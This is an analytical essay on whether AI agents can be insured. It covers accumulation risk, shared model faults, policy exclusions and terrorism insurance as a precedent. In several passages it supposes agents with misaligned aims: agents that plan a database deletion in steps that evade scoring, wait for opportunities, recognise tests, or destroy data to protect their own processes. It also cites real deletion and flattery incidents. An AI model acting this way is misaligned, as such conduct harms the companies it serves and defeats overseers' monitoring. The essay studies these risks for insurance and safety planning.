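The contractual argument against insuring a general agent is stronger than the statistical one. Without a defined role for the agent, the customer can't tell which activities the premium covers, and the person handling a claim can't check why the insurer treated one trace as riskier than another. The statistical argument doesn't show that pricing a general agent is impossible, because an insurer could compress any trace into a short list of numbers.

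The researchers say their method does not apply to agents that create new goals during deployment. This is a serious restriction for insuring against misaligned intent, because a role limits what an agent may do but does not determine its goals. An agent with its own goal could read the job records to plan a deletion, and each of those steps would score zero. The score would rise only at the deletion itself, so the insurer would depend on a check at that moment.

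The statistical result also assumes that past and future jobs are independent draws from the same population. An agent that waits for a good opportunity violates that assumption even if its permissions never change.

### One cause and many claims

Accumulation risk is the chance that one cause produces losses for many insured parties at once. Xu and colleagues model it with a shock that either hits every policy or hits none. Let *q* be the probability of the shock, *m₀* the average loss per policy without it, and *m₁* the average loss with it. As the number of policies grows, the variance of the average loss per policy approaches

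*q*(1 − *q*)(*m₁* − *m₀*)²

Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 1 per cent chance each year that every policy loses $100,000 instead of $1,000. The expected loss per policy is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $100,000 = $1,990. The standard deviation, which measures how far the result typically lies from that average, is √(0.01 × 0.99) × $99,000, or about $9,850. The number of policies does not appear in the formula, so selling more of them does not help:

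| Number of policies | Standard deviation of the average loss, separate shocks | Standard deviation of the average loss, one shared shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9,850 | $9,850 |
| 100 | $985 | $9,850 |
| 10,000 | $99 | $9,850 |

The premium formula gives the same result for both columns because it is applied to one policy at a time. In each column, the worst five years in 100 include one with a loss of $100,000 and four with a loss of $1,000, so the tail loss is the average of the five, $20,800. Excluding administrative costs, the premium is 1.05 × $1,990 + 0.3 × $20,800, or about $8,330.

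An insurer with 10,000 policies would collect about $83 million a year. If shocks hit each policy separately, its claims would be close to $20 million every year, so it would be very safe. If the shocks hit all the policies at once, it would pay $10 million in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the remaining year. Xu and colleagues therefore conclude that insurers must combine pricing from traces with limits, exclusions, government support or reinsurance (insurance that insurers buy for themselves).

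Spreading the policies over different models helps only a little when there are few models. If customers were split evenly among three models, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a shock, the standard deviation would fall from $9,850 to about $5,690. Trout and colleagues report that three developers, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, account for more than 80 per cent of the business market for the most advanced models.

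Cristian Trout, the lead author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurer, so he has a commercial interest in the claim that agents can become insurable. That interest is less likely to have biased the warning about concentration, which makes his employer's product harder to sell.

Accumulation can also come from the three cloud companies that supply about 60 per cent of the computing services agents use, from a fault in a popular tool, or from a court ruling that makes many companies liable at once. According to Trout and colleagues, two things reduce the danger from any one model developer: each developer offers several models that fail in different ways, and most application makers keep another developer's model as a backup. A backup model helps in an outage, but it can't restore a database that the first model has deleted.

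### Shared mistakes and shared aims

Shared mistakes break the assumption of independence just as a shared aim does. Suppose an update causes every copy of a model to treat any folder with "old" in its name as stale. Thousands of companies could lose data in the same week, although none of the agents wanted anything but a tidy drive. What an insurer can learn, and how quickly, differs between a shared mistake and a shared aim:

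| Assumption | Separate mistakes | Shared mistake | Misaligned intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses are independent | Yes | No | No, if copies share the aim |
| The rate is stable | Yes, while the model and the work stay the same | It jumps when the fault appears and falls after a repair | It depends on opportunities, which the agent may choose |
| Past losses help predict future ones | Yes | Partly, because the first cases reveal the fault | Very little before the first attempt |

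After the faulty update, each company's loss would depend on how it had named its folders. Everyone else would learn of the fault from the first few claims, and the developer could withdraw the update. In 2025, OpenAI took about a week to withdraw an update that made its model GPT-4o excessively flattering.

Agents with a shared aim might give no such warning. If they also chose the customers with the most to lose, the insurer would misjudge the severity of losses as well as their frequency. This is the worst case, since an aim that appeared only in some circumstances would produce scattered attempts that an insurer could learn from.

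An insurer covering 1,000 companies like the one in the example would see about 2,000 mistaken deletions a year, give or take about 45, and would know the rate quite precisely after the first year. If it also charged for the small chance that the agents had an unwanted aim, those premiums would look like profit whether the agents had no such aim or had not yet had an opportunity to act on it.

Data on past losses goes out of date quickly, even for losses caused by mistakes. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, last year's claims involve agents that could handle tasks only an eighth as long. Trout and colleagues recommend estimating the frequency of losses from tests of the customer's current system, and the upper end of their severity from red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the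 system misbehave.

That is sensible advice for mistakes, because tests measure the agent the customer uses now. For misaligned intent, it replaces missing claims data with tests that the agent may recognise. Trout and colleagues also put misunderstandings and scheming in one category, "alignment failures", and give the Replit deletion as the example. An insurer that priced the whole category from cases like Replit's would estimate how often agents commit sabotage from cases of mistakes and overeager behaviour.

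### What insurers cover now

Insurance contracts with no terms about AI may still cover its failures, without the insurer having charged for the risk. This is known as silent cover, and it made up more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026, according to Trout and colleagues. A customer with silent cover may not find out whether it is protected until it makes a claim.

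Insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. In January 2026, new standard clauses letting insurers exclude generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) from general liability policies took effect in the United States. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 insurers had filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and that state regulators had approved over 80 per cent of requests. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, counted 2,369 records of such exclusions in force by August.

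A filing doesn't always lead to an exclusion. AIG obtained the option but said it had no plans to use it. But some of the wording is very broad. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose its cover because somebody suing it mentioned AI. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

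These clauses do not distinguish a program that drafts letters from an agent that can delete a server. On 10 July, 11 days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, the body that writes the standard clauses confirmed that it was drafting separate exclusions for agents.

Other insurers now sell explicit cover for AI. CFC added it to seven types of policy in June. Munich Re and its customer agree on an error rate for an AI system, and the policy pays if the system does worse. This arrangement suits mistakes better than misaligned intent, which may have no measurable rate. Armilla sells cover of up to $25 million, and AIUC sells up to $50 million to customers whose agents pass its certification and quarterly tests.

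Those limits would cover the losses from many database deletions, but a large company could lose far more. It cannot expect to recover the rest from the model's developer. OpenAI's standard business terms, which CSIS quotes, limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, whom CSIS cites, argued in May that worries about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate market to develop, as one did for cyberattacks. That seems likely for ordinary mistakes, which produce a steady supply of claims that insurers can learn from. Their argument is weaker for misaligned intent, where insurers may have no claims to study before a very large one. CSIS takes the worries about insuring AI more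 seriously, but it recommends licensed AI verifiers as part of the solution, and the nonprofit Fathom, which sponsored its research, developed that idea.

### Whose intention counts

Liability policies commonly exclude harm that the insured party expected or intended, since people could otherwise buy insurance against their own deliberate acts. The company's agent might, for example, destroy a customer's database to protect one of its own processes. Trout and colleagues ask whether an exclusion would apply to harm an agent causes deceptively or against its developer's wishes, and they say traditional policies don't adequately address this.

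The most natural reading favours the company. The company is the insured party and did not want the deletion, so from its point of view the agent's deliberate act is as accidental as a fire. Other policy wording could change the result. CSIS describes advice to heads of security to check how their policies define a "user". If the word means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what a rogue agent does.

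The company's position would also be weaker after a first incident. If its investigators put the probability of misaligned intent at 17 per cent, as in the earlier example, and the company restored the agent's permissions anyway, the insurer could argue that the company should have expected the next deletion. A company that foresees this argument has a reason not to investigate. Trout and colleagues cite evidence from cyber insurance that lawyers suppress investigators' findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This would also keep the findings out of incident records.

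An insurance policy that depends on the agent's motive would be hard to apply. Anthropic took six weeks to revise its diagnosis of its own models, even though it could rerun them and examine their activations. A claims assessor will usually have at most the logs.

Insurers could more easily write policies around facts they can check in a log, such as whether the agent exceeded its written permissions. But excluding all unauthorised actions would also remove cover for overeager behaviour. PocketOS's agent had no permission to delete the storage volume, and a small company would want to insure against that sort of loss. A policy that covers unauthorised actions up to a fixed limit, whatever their cause, would keep this cover while still relying on facts in the log.

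A different exclusion could leave the customer without cover for misaligned intent, even if it doesn't mention intent. To control accumulation, Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses that originate in the underlying model. They admit that insurers cannot enforce this without detailed logs, and that investigators may have to rerun the agent's instructions on the bare model. An unwanted aim would usually originate in the model, so a company with this exclusion would probably be insured against its own set-up errors but keep nearly all the risk of misaligned intent.

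The number of events matters too, because deductibles and limits often apply to each event. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. Suppose 20 copies of an agent each delete a database, and the policy has the $10,000 deductible and $50,000 limit used earlier:

| Loss from each deletion | Insurer pays if there are 20 events | Insurer pays if there is one event |
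|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $50,000 |
| $2,000 | Nothing | $30,000 |

There is good reason to treat the deletions as one event if they served the same aim or resulted from the same misreading of a folder name. The company should settle in the contract whether such deletions count as one event. It should count insurance as a cap on its loss from misaligned intent only if the policy clearly covers harm that an agent causes on purpose.

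### Terrorism insurance as a precedent

Insurers already cover terrorism, which is one kind of purposeful harm. Before September 2001, many American property policies covered it without charging enough for it. The attacks destroyed property worth about $42 billion in today's money, and insurers then began excluding terrorism. Borrowers could no longer meet the insurance conditions in their loans. According to Trout and colleagues, construction projects stopped and airlines grounded their aircraft until the government intervened.

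The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 made the U.S. federal government a reinsurer for catastrophic losses from terrorism. The Treasury secretary certifies which attacks qualify. Britain had created a similar scheme, Pool Re, in 1993, after reinsurers stopped covering terrorism because of bombings by the Provisional IRA.

The frequency of terrorist attacks, like that of a misaligned agent's harmful acts, depends on deliberate choices. Attackers choose their targets and adapt to defences, so the number of past attacks is a poor guide to the future. A government backstop makes terrorism insurable by limiting how much private insurers can lose, though it doesn't make attacks easier to predict. As part of the American programme, the Federal Insurance Office also asks insurers each year to model the losses from a specified attack scenario.

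A company can estimate the worst loss its agents could cause without estimating any probability. It can assume that an agent is trying to do as much damage as possible, list everything the agent's permissions let it reach, and add up the cost. The total is the loss the company would have to survive, and the list shows which permission or missing backup contributes most to it.

The comparison with terrorism has limits. A bomb damages one place, whereas copies of a model can run in thousands of companies at once. A company also chooses its agents and their permissions, while the owner of an office tower has little influence over terrorists. Generous cover could therefore make companies careless, which economists call moral hazard. A large deductible would give them a reason to keep backups out of their agents' reach.

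Certification would also be harder, because experts might argue for months about whether an agent had misaligned intent, whereas the purpose of a bombing is usually plain. CSIS cites the 2017 NotPetya malware attack, after which the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to losses of about $1.4 billion, and did not settle until January 2024. CSIS therefore wants any law on AI catastrophes to specify in advance the type of model failure, the size of the loss and who certifies it. If the law required only that one model had caused losses above a certain amount, victims could be paid without anyone having to prove the model's intent.

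CSIS prefers to model AI insurance on the American system for nuclear accidents. Ordinary insurers there pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear power industry jointly pays about the next $13 billion, and the government is the backstop for losses beyond that. The industry therefore has a lot of its own money at risk before taxpayers pay anything. CSIS concedes that the system would need a new design for AI, because regulators know where every reactor is, while businesses have built AI models into millions of separate processes.

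Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer some cover for AI catastrophes costing up to about $50 billion, and almost none above that. They place scenarios in which people lose control of advanced AI above this limit. For these they suggest government backing, a mutual insurer that the leading AI developers would own and fund, and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens.

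A mutual would be better placed than an outside insurer to judge misaligned intent, because its members could require one another to disclose training records and internal incidents. Nuclear operators have run a mutual this way, inspecting one another's plants and charging lower premiums for safer ones. But an AI mutual would have only a handful of members, and they train their models by similar methods, so a single flaw could lead several of them to file claims at once.
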